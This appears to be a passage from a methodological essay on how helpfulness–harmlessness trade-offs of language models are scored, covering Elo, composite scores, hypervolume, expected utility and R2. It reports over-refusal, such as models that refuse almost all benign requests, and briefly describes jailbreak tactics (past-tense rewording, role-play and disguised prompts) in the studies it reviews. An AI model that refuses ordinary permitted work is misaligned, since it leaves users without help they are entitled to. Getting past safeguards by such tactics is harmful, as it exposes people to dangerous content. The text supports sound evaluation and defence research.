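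The paper concludes that its four Korean models "consistently achieve favorable safety–utility trade-offs", which is hard to reconcile with the results in an appendix. There, Solar Open has low harm but the highest over-refusal of any model, about 19%, while the other three have above-median harm and low over-refusal. None of the four is in the ideal quadrant. Calling their trade-offs favourable requires a rule for weighing harm against over-refusal, which median lines don't provide.

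The appendix also uses a fixed target, a harm score below 15% with over-refusal below 2%, which no model meets. Whether a model meets this target does not depend on the other models in the pool, though someone still had to choose the two limits.

The ratio and the difference between the same study's refusal rates rank English and Korean in opposite orders. Open-source models refused 23.2% of the harmful prompts and 4.6% of the benign ones in English. With the prompts translated into Korean, they refused 26.5% and 5.9%. The difference is larger in Korean, at 20.6 points against 18.6, but the ratio is larger in English, at 5.0 against 4.5. If the benign set had contained enough borderline prompts to raise both benign rates by ten points, the ratio would also have been larger in Korean, at 1.67 against 1.59.

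### Why only differences in Elo matter

Elo ratings are another common way to compare models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example. Crowdworkers talked to a model and saw two responses at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful response, and in another they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The paper plots Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also shows how often crowdworkers preferred each model to a fixed comparison model with 52 billion parameters. Models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke than models trained for both.

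On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Only the difference d appears in this formula, so adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change the predictions. According to *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a difference of 1 in the scores of a preference model, another name for a reward model, converts to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Elo ratings lack a natural zero for the same reason that reward model scores do.

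Researchers set the zero point differently. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) set Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 to zero and compared a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. The public model scored 6 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the standard model scored 8 and 22. The public model's harmlessness score of 0 means only that raters preferred its responses as often as Claude Instant's. The standard model's 22-point lead in harmlessness corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

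*Safe RLHF* (2023) started its ratings at 1,200 and reported gains over an earlier model, Alpaca-7B. According to human raters, its final model gained 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, equivalent to winning 89% and 80% of comparisons. According to GPT-4, it gained 245 and 268. Which improved more therefore depends on the judge, but the starting value of 1,200 doesn't affect the gains reported by either.

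Multiplying Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would make the comparison depend on the score assigned to the baseline model. Suppose model A beats the baseline model by 300 points on helpfulness and 20 on harmlessness, while model B beats it by 100 on each. With the baseline at zero, B has the larger product, 10,000 to 6,000. With the baseline at 1,200, A has the larger product, 1.83 million to 1.69 million.

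Elo ratings can also depend on the pool, because real preferences don't always fit a single scale. Suppose A beats B in 52% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted ratings have the same order as the average win rates, which are 56% for A and 69% for B. B therefore gets a higher rating than A, but A would be rated higher if C were removed from the pool.

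### An overall score that rewards refusing almost everything

Some studies combine several rates into one score. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied an attack that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking how people used to make a Molotov cocktail. Their defence, ASGuard, retrains a model while temporarily scaling the activity of the components most involved in the failure. They compared it with other defences on four open models.

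Their overall score is the average of two numbers. One is the fall in the attack's success rate, in percentage points. The other, called the R-Score, is the average of these three terms, expressed as a percentage:

- (T − T₀)/(100 − T₀), where T is the percentage of toxic requests refused
- 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀), where H is the percentage of difficult benign requests refused
- 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀, where M is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge

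The subscript 0 marks the original model's result before any defence. The next table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with all rates expressed so that higher is better. The last column, calculated for this report, is the plain average of the three rates.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks resisted | Toxic requests refused | Benign requests answered | Published overall score | Plain average |
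|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASGuard | 92 | 98.0 | 29.5 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning with 30% refusals | 100 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| RepBend | 70 | 75.4 | 87.8 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Head ablation | 59 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 38.5 | 74.8 |
| Original model | 49 | 79.5 | 87.1 | – | 71.9 |

The fine-tuned version refuses 98.5% of the difficult benign requests but ranks second, 0.1 points behind ASGuard. Park and colleagues call it "practically unusable" and describe its high score as a Pyrrhic victory. Under the plain average, it ranks last of the ten versions in the study, and RepBend, a rival defence, ranks first.

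The formula explains the high rank. Over-refusal is one of three terms in the R-Score, which is half of the overall score, so refusing every benign request lowers the overall score by at most 16.7 points. The fine-tuned version loses 16.4 points for over-refusal, but gains 25.5 for stopping the attack and 16.3 for refusing more toxic requests. The original model would score 33.3 under the same formula, far below the fine-tuned version, which answers almost nothing.

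The original model also determines how much each rate counts. Qwen already refused 79.5% of toxic requests, so it could improve by at most 20.5 points, and each of those points adds 0.81 to the overall score. Over-refusal could rise by 87.1 points, so each point subtracts only 0.19.

If the original model had refused 81.5% of toxic requests instead of 79.5%, the fine-tuned version would have ranked first, by 0.02 points. It would also have ranked first if the original model had refused 10% of benign requests instead of 12.9%. Neither change affects how the two defended versions behave. ASGuard's lead is also too small to mean much, since ASGuard would lose it if the attack's success rate against it rose by one percentage point.

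On Gemma-2-9B, the original model refused 96.7% of toxic requests, so its refusal rate could rise by at most 3.3 points. One version refused 91.9%, a drop of 4.8 points. The formula divides that drop by the 3.3 points available, giving a score of −145% on that term. This accounts for most of the fall in the version's R-Score, to 5.9.

Park and colleagues also plot a Pareto front for each model, with the fall in attack success on the horizontal axis and the R-Score on the vertical. Over-refusal makes up only a third of the R-Score. The fine-tuned Qwen stops every attack, so no other version can beat it on the horizontal axis, and it stays on the front. Comparing versions by dominance avoids hidden baselines only when neither axis is a weighted combination of other scores.

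The R-Score also hides differences below zero, because Park and colleagues report negative values as zero. In a test with another attack, fine-tuning produced a version of Llama that refused only 59.3% of toxic requests and 1.6% of benign ones. RepBend produced a version that refused 68.7% of toxic requests and 78.9% of benign ones. Both have an R-Score of zero, although the first is too permissive and the second is too strict.

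A simpler composite score gives refusal a different advantage. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, add a win rate for helpfulness to a score for truthful and informative answers, subtract the percentage of unsafe answers, and divide by three. Adding the percentage of safe answers instead would raise every model's score by 33.3 without changing the order. A model that refused everything would presumably win no comparisons, give no informative answers and produce nothing unsafe, so it would score 0 and rank above the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which scores −3.4.

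Kashyap and colleagues call the composite a coarse summary because its parts use different scales and judges, and they also draw conclusions from the separate measures. Their lead on the composite also depends on which responses they score. On LLaMA-2-7B, their method scores 56.5 when each measure uses a response produced for that objective, but 54.6 when one response must satisfy all three objectives. The closest rival, TrinityX, scores 55.1 according to its own paper.

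### What counts as harmless

Evaluators have to decide how harmless a refusal is before they combine scores. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts and gets the highest harmlessness score in the comparison. Under the rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, a refusal gets 0 for harmlessness unless it suggests a next step or tries to reduce harm. Only detailed, well-reasoned responses can score 2 or 3.

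In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told its raters to mark down evasive answers when both responses were harmless. One model in the study became less helpful as training went on, and this rule lowered its harmlessness score too, so that score partly measured helpfulness.

Changing how refusals are scored is more serious than changing the zero or the scale, because it can change the order of models on harmlessness itself. A model that always refuses can be the most harmless in one study and rank below a model that explains its refusals in another. This also affects dominance comparisons, so two scatter plots with the same axis labels can show different models as dominant.

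### The test prompts set the scale

The choice of test prompts affects a score much like a choice of zero and scale. Suppose a fraction e of the prompts are so easy that every model passes, and a fraction f are so hard that every model fails. A model that passes a share s of the remaining prompts then scores

e + (1 − e − f)s.

Easy prompts raise every score and shrink the differences between models. If the evaluator doubles the size of the harmlessness test with requests that no model answers harmfully, P's harmlessness rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and Q's from 0.7 to 0.85. P now leads on the average, by 0.825 to 0.775, and on the product, where Q led before. Doubling the helpfulness test with easy prompts instead puts Q ahead on the average, by 0.775 to 0.725. Neither change affects dominance, because the models keep the same order on each objective.

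Paired comparisons have the same problem. A model that wins 80% of comparisons leads by 241 Elo points. If half of the prompts in a new test produce responses that raters can't tell apart, its win rate falls to 65% and its lead to 108 points.

Li and colleagues' results include a reversal between two sets of prompts. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B and scored it with the same two reward models on both sets, then averaged helpfulness and harmlessness:

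| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | Average | HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33, 1.78 | 2.06 | 5.75, 5.25 | 5.50 |
| Trained only for harmlessness | −7.21, 13.05 | 2.92 | −2.53, 13.07 | 5.27 |

The model that refuses most prompts does better than its starting model on PKU-SafeRLHF but worse on HH-RLHF. Training for harmlessness raised the harmlessness score by 11.3 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 7.8 on HH-RLHF, where the starting model was already safer. Helpfulness fell by a similar amount on both. The evaluations also differ in that PKU-SafeRLHF uses the same prompts for both objectives, whereas HH-RLHF has 6,240 prompts for helpfulness and a separate 2,312 for harmlessness.

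A moderate change of scale would reverse either result. Shrinking the harmlessness scores by 16% would put the starting model ahead on PKU-SafeRLHF, and stretching them by 6% would put the refusing model ahead on HH-RLHF. Reward differences of the same size predict the same odds that a judge prefers one response, so the units are not completely arbitrary. But that doesn't make a win on harmlessness as valuable as a win on helpfulness.

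The two versions of Li and colleagues' own method also rank differently on the two datasets. One leads by 7.70 to 7.24 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other leads by 11.23 to 11.19 on HH-RLHF. The 0.04 lead on HH-RLHF would disappear if the harmlessness scores were 30% larger. When GPT-4o judged responses to different prompts, the version that led on PKU-SafeRLHF was clearly better.

*ROK-FORTRESS* shows that rewording the same requests can reverse a finding. Its harmful prompts use tricks such as role-play and disguised text, which the prompt writers had refined against American models and Llama. With these prompts, open-source models had harm scores 13.7 points lower in Korean than in English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues then removed the tricks and asked for the same harmful content in one or two plain sentences. With these plain requests, open-source models complied more often in Korean than in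 English, by 6.0 points. Closed models were more cautious in Korean with both sets of prompts, by 4.0 and 4.5 points.

The harm score and the compliance rate are different measures, so the sizes of these effects are not directly comparable. But the change of direction suggests that open models seemed safe in Korean partly because the tricks became less effective when translated. Models also complied with plain requests much less often, at only 9.6% on average.

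Benign prompts vary in difficulty too. *ROK-FORTRESS* uses benign requests meant to fall close to the threshold of harm, and Park and colleagues used benign prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them. Solar Open's 19% and ASGuard's 70.5% are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't estimate how often users would see a needless refusal. Averaging either figure with a harm rate from another test also averages two arbitrary levels of difficulty.

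### Reporting the two rates separately

Researchers can publish the rates side by side instead of combining them, as Bai and colleagues did with their Elo scores. The comparison then no longer depends on the zero point, scale or pool, but it still depends on the prompts and the definition of harm.

Comparing models on separate rates can rule out many of them. Park and colleagues' study of Qwen compares ten versions, including the original model. On attack success and over-refusal alone, RepBend dominates seven of them. That leaves RepBend, ASGuard and a version that refuses almost everything, which a developer can immediately reject.

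Dominance can rule out fewer versions when an evaluation adds measures. If the share of toxic requests refused is a third measure, nine of the ten versions are non-dominated, because RepBend refuses fewer toxic requests than any other version and so can't dominate any of them. Some of the nine are non-dominated only because of differences of a few tenths of a point. Adding the MMLU score as a fourth measure leaves the same nine.

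A training program that picks checkpoints automatically needs a rule for choosing among the non-dominated ones, and so does a company that can release only one model. If an evaluation doesn't include a rule, readers have to use their own, perhaps based on how a plot looks. For Qwen, they would have to choose between RepBend, which lets 30% of attacks through and refuses 12% of difficult benign requests, and ASGuard, which lets 8% of attacks through and refuses 70% of those requests.

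## Measures that replace or constrain the reference point

Several measures score a set of policies without a reference point. For each, the evaluator must choose something else, such as a distribution of preference weights or an ideal point, and that choice can also determine which set scores higher.

### Hypervolume as an average over directions

Hypervolume is easier to compare with these measures when it is written in terms of directions. Let θ be an angle at the reference point, running from 0° (only helpfulness improves) to 90° (only harmlessness improves). Let R(θ) be the distance in that direction from the reference point to the edge of the region that a set dominates. A thin slice with angle dθ is nearly a triangle with area ½R(θ)²dθ, so for two objectives

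HV = ½ ∫ R(θ)² dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/2.

*Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that hypervolume can be written as an average over directions for any number of objectives. With two objectives, it is π/4 times the average of R² over evenly spread directions θ. For one policy with margins a and b over the reference point, R is the smaller of a/cos θ and b/sin θ. For a set of policies, R is the largest of these values.

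The formula also gives a quick estimate of hypervolume by averaging over random directions. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, which introduced HaM, suggests this estimate because the computation its exact method needs grows exponentially with the number of policies.

So hypervolume is already an average over trade-offs, and the reference point determines how much each trade-off counts. Take the earlier families A, with policies at (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2), and B, with policies at (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6):

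| Reference point | Directions in which A reaches farther than B | Larger hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.13) | 16% | B |
| (0, 0) | 35% | B |
| (−0.175, −0.175) | 52% | tie |
| (−0.42, −0.42) | 64% | A |

A reaches farther in directions close to either axis, where the edge of the region depends only on the best score on one objective. These directions make up 28% of the total for A when measured from the origin and 56% when measured from (−0.42, −0.42). The share approaches 100% as the reference point recedes equally on both axes. Choosing a reference point therefore amounts to choosing a distribution of preferences, although few evaluators would recognise this.

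### Expected utility

*Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) argues that researchers should compare multi-objective learning algorithms by their value to users. It proposes two metrics, expected utility and maximum utility loss. To compute expected utility with weighted sums, an evaluator draws many weights w for helpfulness, finds the highest value of w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness among the policies in the set for each weight, and averages those values.

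Expected utility doesn't need a reference point. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score raises the expected utility of every set by the same amount, so the order stays the same. This is a real advantage with reward models, whose zero is arbitrary. But the evaluator still has to choose a distribution of weights and put the objectives on comparable scales, and either choice can reverse the order of A and B:

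| Weights on helpfulness | Harmlessness scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | original | **0.725** | 0.675 |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.7 | original | 0.620 | **0.660** |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.7 | tripled | **1.450** | 1.350 |

A's specialist policies serve users with strong preferences, so A wins if the evaluator includes such users and loses if most users want a balance. Tripling the harmlessness scores gives harmlessness more weight for every user, which favours A's most harmless policy. Hypervolume rankings would stay the same as long as the evaluator also tripled the reference point's harmlessness value.

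Expected utility based on weighted sums can also miss an improvement. If A's middle policy moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.54), the new family dominates the old one, and its hypervolume from the origin rises from 0.410 to 0.436. Its expected utility stays the same under every distribution of weights, because at every weight at least one of the specialists still has a higher weighted score than the middle policy.

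Hypervolume and average weighted score often rank the same method first but order the rest differently. On Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, however, Panacea ranked last by hypervolume and first by average weighted score.

### Maximum utility loss

Expected utility can hide a group of users whom a set of policies serves badly. Maximum utility loss measures the worst case instead. For each possible user, the evaluator subtracts the value of the best policy in the set from the value of the best policy on the true front. The maximum utility loss is the largest of these differences.

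The true front is usually unknown. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, estimate it by pooling the final fronts of all the methods they compare, so the result depends on which methods they include. With weighted sums and a pool of only A and B, A's largest loss is 0.10, for a user who weights both objectives equally, and B's is 0.20, for a user who cares about only one. If a third method contributes a policy at (0.85, 0.85), A's largest loss rises to 0.30 while B's stays at 0.20, so B now ranks above A. A strong third method causes this reversal, whereas a weak one can cause a similar reversal when researchers set a hypervolume reference point at the lowest observed scores.

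The evaluator also has to choose which users to consider. Röpke and colleagues generate random increasing piecewise linear functions to represent these users, and note that their procedure favours risk-averse users. They adopted the metric alongside hypervolume partly because the choice of reference point can distort hypervolume results.

They tested IPRO, their method for finding a front one policy at a time, on three simulated tasks. In Minecart, an agent collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. IPRO's hypervolume was comparable to its rivals', but with two of its three learning algorithms its maximum utility loss was lower than any rival's. Two of the rivals did better on a third metric, the largest distance from a point on the pooled front to the nearest policy found, scoring 0.42 against 0.54 and 0.66 for those two versions of IPRO. In Deep Sea Treasure, hypervolume and maximum utility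 loss gave consistent results. The front there has concave regions, and the two methods that rely on weighted sums did clearly worse on both metrics.

### Weighted hypervolume

Weighted hypervolume still needs a reference point, but it integrates a weight function over the dominated region instead of measuring the region's area. Auger and colleagues describe it as a way to steer a search towards outcomes a user prefers.

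*Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (Emmerich, 2026) shows that if the weight is a product of one function per objective, weighted hypervolume equals ordinary hypervolume after rescaling each objective. For example, measuring area after the earlier conversion to log-odds is the same as measuring it in probabilities with a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)) on each objective. This weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.9, which is why P, with its helpfulness of 0.9, overtook Q.

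The rescaling can also reflect a user's stated requirements. In one construction that Emmerich discusses, the user sets a reservation level and an aspiration level for each objective, which are given values of 0 and 1 respectively. A curve between the two shows how much each improvement matters.

Emmerich also proves that weighted hypervolume is guaranteed to give a dominating set a strictly higher value only if the weight is positive almost everywhere. For example, if a developer considers harmlessness of 0.8 good enough and gives no weight to anything above it, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 won't change the weighted hypervolume.

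### The R2 indicator

R2 measures losses from an ideal point instead of gains over a poor one. Let x and y be a policy's losses of helpfulness and harmlessness compared with the ideal. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the policy's penalty is the larger of wx and (1 − w)y. R2 takes the smallest penalty in the set at each weight and averages it over all weights, so lower is better:

R2 = ∫ min over policies of max(wx, (1 − w)y) dw, with w running from 0 to 1.

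Most studies approximate this average with a finite list of weights, so at most one policy per weight contributes to a set's score, and adding another non-dominated policy may not change it. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, derive an exact formula for two objectives and show that the exact score improves whenever a set gains a policy that none of its members matches or dominates. They recommend it for problems where the best possible value is easier to identify than the worst. The ideal rate of harmful answers is clearly zero, but a reward model score has no natural maximum, so the evaluator would have to choose one.

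On a scale where the ideal point has losses of 0 and the nadir point has losses of 1, R2 is 0.75 for a single policy at the nadir point and 1/6 for a complete straight front. R2 and hypervolume can rank the two families differently. With the ideal point at (1, 1), A has a lower, and therefore better, R2 than B (0.194 to 0.229), but B has the larger hypervolume from the origin. A's lead almost disappears (0.1545 to 0.1550) if the ideal point moves in to the best observed scores, (0.9, 0.9), and grows (0.860 to 0.976) if it moves out to (2, 2). A distant ideal point favours the family with the best scores on single objectives, as a distant reference point does.

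No choice of weights makes weighted hypervolume equal to exact R2 in general. Emmerich proves this with a policy that ties with the reference point on one objective and beats it on the other. This policy covers no area, so its hypervolume is zero under any weighting, but if it halves the loss on the second objective, R2 improves from 0.75 to 0.58. R2 would therefore reward extreme policies that add nothing to hypervolume when the reference point is at the nadir point. Schäpermeier and Kerschke leave open which sets of policies exact R2 favours compared with hypervolume.

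### Whether a model follows the stated preference

All of these measures can give a high score to a model that ignores its user. If a model swaps family A's two specialists, users who mainly want harmlessness get the most helpful policy and vice versa, but hypervolume stays the same. Expected utility as defined above also stays the same, because the definition assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set. If the evaluator instead averages the scores users actually receive, as Lee and colleagues do, the result falls from 0.725 to 0.375.

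In a 2026 study of controllability, de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose directly measuring how closely an agent's scores follow the weights on its objectives. They run the agent at many weight settings and compute Spearman's rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score. A value of 1 means the score always rises with the weight, 0 means there is no consistent relationship, and −1 means the score always falls as the weight rises.

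They tested this on three video games, each with three objectives. MOPPO takes the preference weights as an input. PPO, a standard algorithm, trains on a single combined reward without using the weights.

| Game | Hypervolume: PPO, MOPPO | Expected utility: PPO, MOPPO | MOPPO's rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA (team battle) | **1.330**, 0.365 | **2.31**, 1.69 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | **1.168**, 1.021 | **1.99**, 1.97 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
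| Tetris | 0.127, **0.428** | 5.68, **5.82** | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

PPO has the larger hypervolume and the higher expected utility in two of the three games, although nobody can steer it. The rank correlations also show problems within MOPPO. In Snake, raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains made the agent do this less. The researchers suspect the reward design is the cause.

PPO often played better, and a user might prefer a good agent with fixed behaviour to a steerable but weaker one, so these results don't show that PPO's hypervolume score was misleading. Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure quality. A chatbot whose harmlessness rises by only 0.001 at each of eleven settings gets a perfect correlation of 1, even if all its answers are poor. Rank correlation is therefore useful only alongside another measure. But it avoids the problems of zero,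 scale and pool, because it uses only the order of one model's scores on one objective.

### A study that made expected utility its main metric

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) had to choose between hypervolume and expected utility. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* studies a shortcut for training one model to serve many preferences. When an agent tries to follow one set of weights but achieves a different trade-off, the shortcut relabels the attempt as if the user had requested that trade-off.

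One paper made expected utility its primary metric because the reference point is a free parameter in hypervolume. Its rule was to report a hypervolume result only if the direction was the same under two reference points and two ways of normalising the scores.

The study's methods include both metrics, but its results tables contain only expected utility, so they do not show whether the two agree. By expected utility, relabelling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, improved them in one and made no clear difference in 16.

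To find out which users lost, Bonin and colleagues computed the share of preference weights at which the relabelled agent delivered less than 90% of the baseline's utility. This share averaged 69% in the harmed combinations, but fell to 6% when they blended one part of the achieved trade-off with three parts of the requested one. The share tracked the harm better than a count of the distinct trade-offs an agent offered. Its rank correlation with the change in expected utility was −0.73, compared with 0.40 for the count.

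Whether an agent meets the 90% threshold depends on where the score scale puts zero. If the baseline scores 10 and the new agent scores 8.5, the ratio is 85% and the agent fails. Adding 100 to both scores raises the ratio to 98.6%, and the agent passes. For reward model scores, a limit on the absolute loss would be safer than a percentage.

An arbitrary zero also distorted training. The standard form of relabelling replaces negative scores with zero, so it could never assign weight to an energy cost, which is always negative. This made relabelling seem very harmful on one task, but the effect disappeared when the researchers rescaled each objective instead.

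### Fixing the reference point in advance

Evaluators who keep using hypervolume can remove some of its problems by fixing the reference point before they see any results. Nobody can then pick the point that favours a particular method, and a weak competitor can't move it. They have to fix the point's actual coordinates, because a rule such as "the lowest observed score minus 10% of the range" still lets the results move the point, even if the rule is written down beforehand. The rule r = 1 + 1/H also depends on the results, since it needs the best and worst values on the front.

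When reward models provide the scores, an evaluator could name a public model in advance, score it on the test prompts, and place the reference point a stated distance below its scores. A pilot run with policies outside the comparison would help set the distance.

### Using a minimum acceptable level

A reference point has a clearer meaning if it marks the minimum helpfulness and harmlessness a developer requires before release. The right ranking can then depend on the product. Suppose the maker of a coding assistant requires at least 0.4 on both. Family B then has a hypervolume of 0.08, and family A has 0.01, all of it from A's middle policy. The maker of a homework helper for children might require 0.75 on harmlessness but only 0.1 on helpfulness. Family A then has 0.015, and B has 0 because neither of its policies is harmless enough.

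When the reference point is set at a minimum requirement, hypervolume gives almost no credit to a policy that barely meets that requirement. With floors of 0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, a policy at (0.9, 0.62), with helpfulness listed first, scores 0.018, while one at (0.3, 0.8) scores 0.06. The first policy scores lower even though it is acceptable and three times as helpful. A developer who regards anything above the floor as safe enough should use the floor only to exclude policies, then measure the remaining ones from a lower reference point. From (0, 0), the first policy scores 0.558 and the second 0.24. An evaluation that uses a floor should state whether the floor serves as the reference point or only excludes policies.

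### Reporting where a ranking holds

For two families and two objectives, researchers can report every reference point at once. The gap formula shows that A has the larger hypervolume whenever

r₁ + r₂ < −0.35,

and B has the larger one whenever the sum is greater, as long as the reference point is below all the policies. This single line contains more information than a table of hypervolumes from four reference points. Readers can see that B leads from any point with non-negative coordinates, and that an evaluator has to go well below zero to put A ahead.

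With many methods, a paper could print each family's hypervolume from one reference point and its best score on each objective, so that readers can calculate the hypervolume from other reference points. With three or more objectives, it could instead report the earlier check of every combination of lowest and highest plausible values. Either way, it should also report the variation between training runs, because a lead can hold over a wide region of reference points and still be smaller than that variation.

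### Reporting dominance first

Before reporting any hypervolume, evaluators can state which families dominate which. They can also count how many policies in each family are dominated by a policy in the other. For A and B, this is true of one of A's three policies and none of B's two. Neither family dominates the other, so any overall ranking of the two depends on preferences.

Reporting whether one family of policies dominates another takes almost no effort, but it often doesn't settle which family is better. Large families rarely dominate each other, and one unusual policy is enough to prevent it.

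### Who decides the safety floor

One objection to stated floors is that they bring value judgements into what should be a technical measurement. How much harmlessness a chatbot needs depends on who uses it and what counts as harm, and researchers have no special authority to settle either. A developer could also choose a floor that its own model meets and a competitor's does not.

However, an evaluator who leaves out the floor still makes a judgement, because even a default reference point implies an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. Critics can challenge the reasons for a floor only if the evaluator gives them. They can then argue that it is too low for children or too high for security researchers, and recalculate the ranking with a different one.

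The reply works only if outsiders can understand the floor. Most readers cannot interpret a harmlessness floor of −0.5 on a reward model, but a customer or a regulator could reject a limit of two harmful answers per hundred prompts on a public test. A developer could still choose a self-serving floor, but the risk is smaller if the developer commits to it before testing and reports how far the floor could move before the ranking changed.
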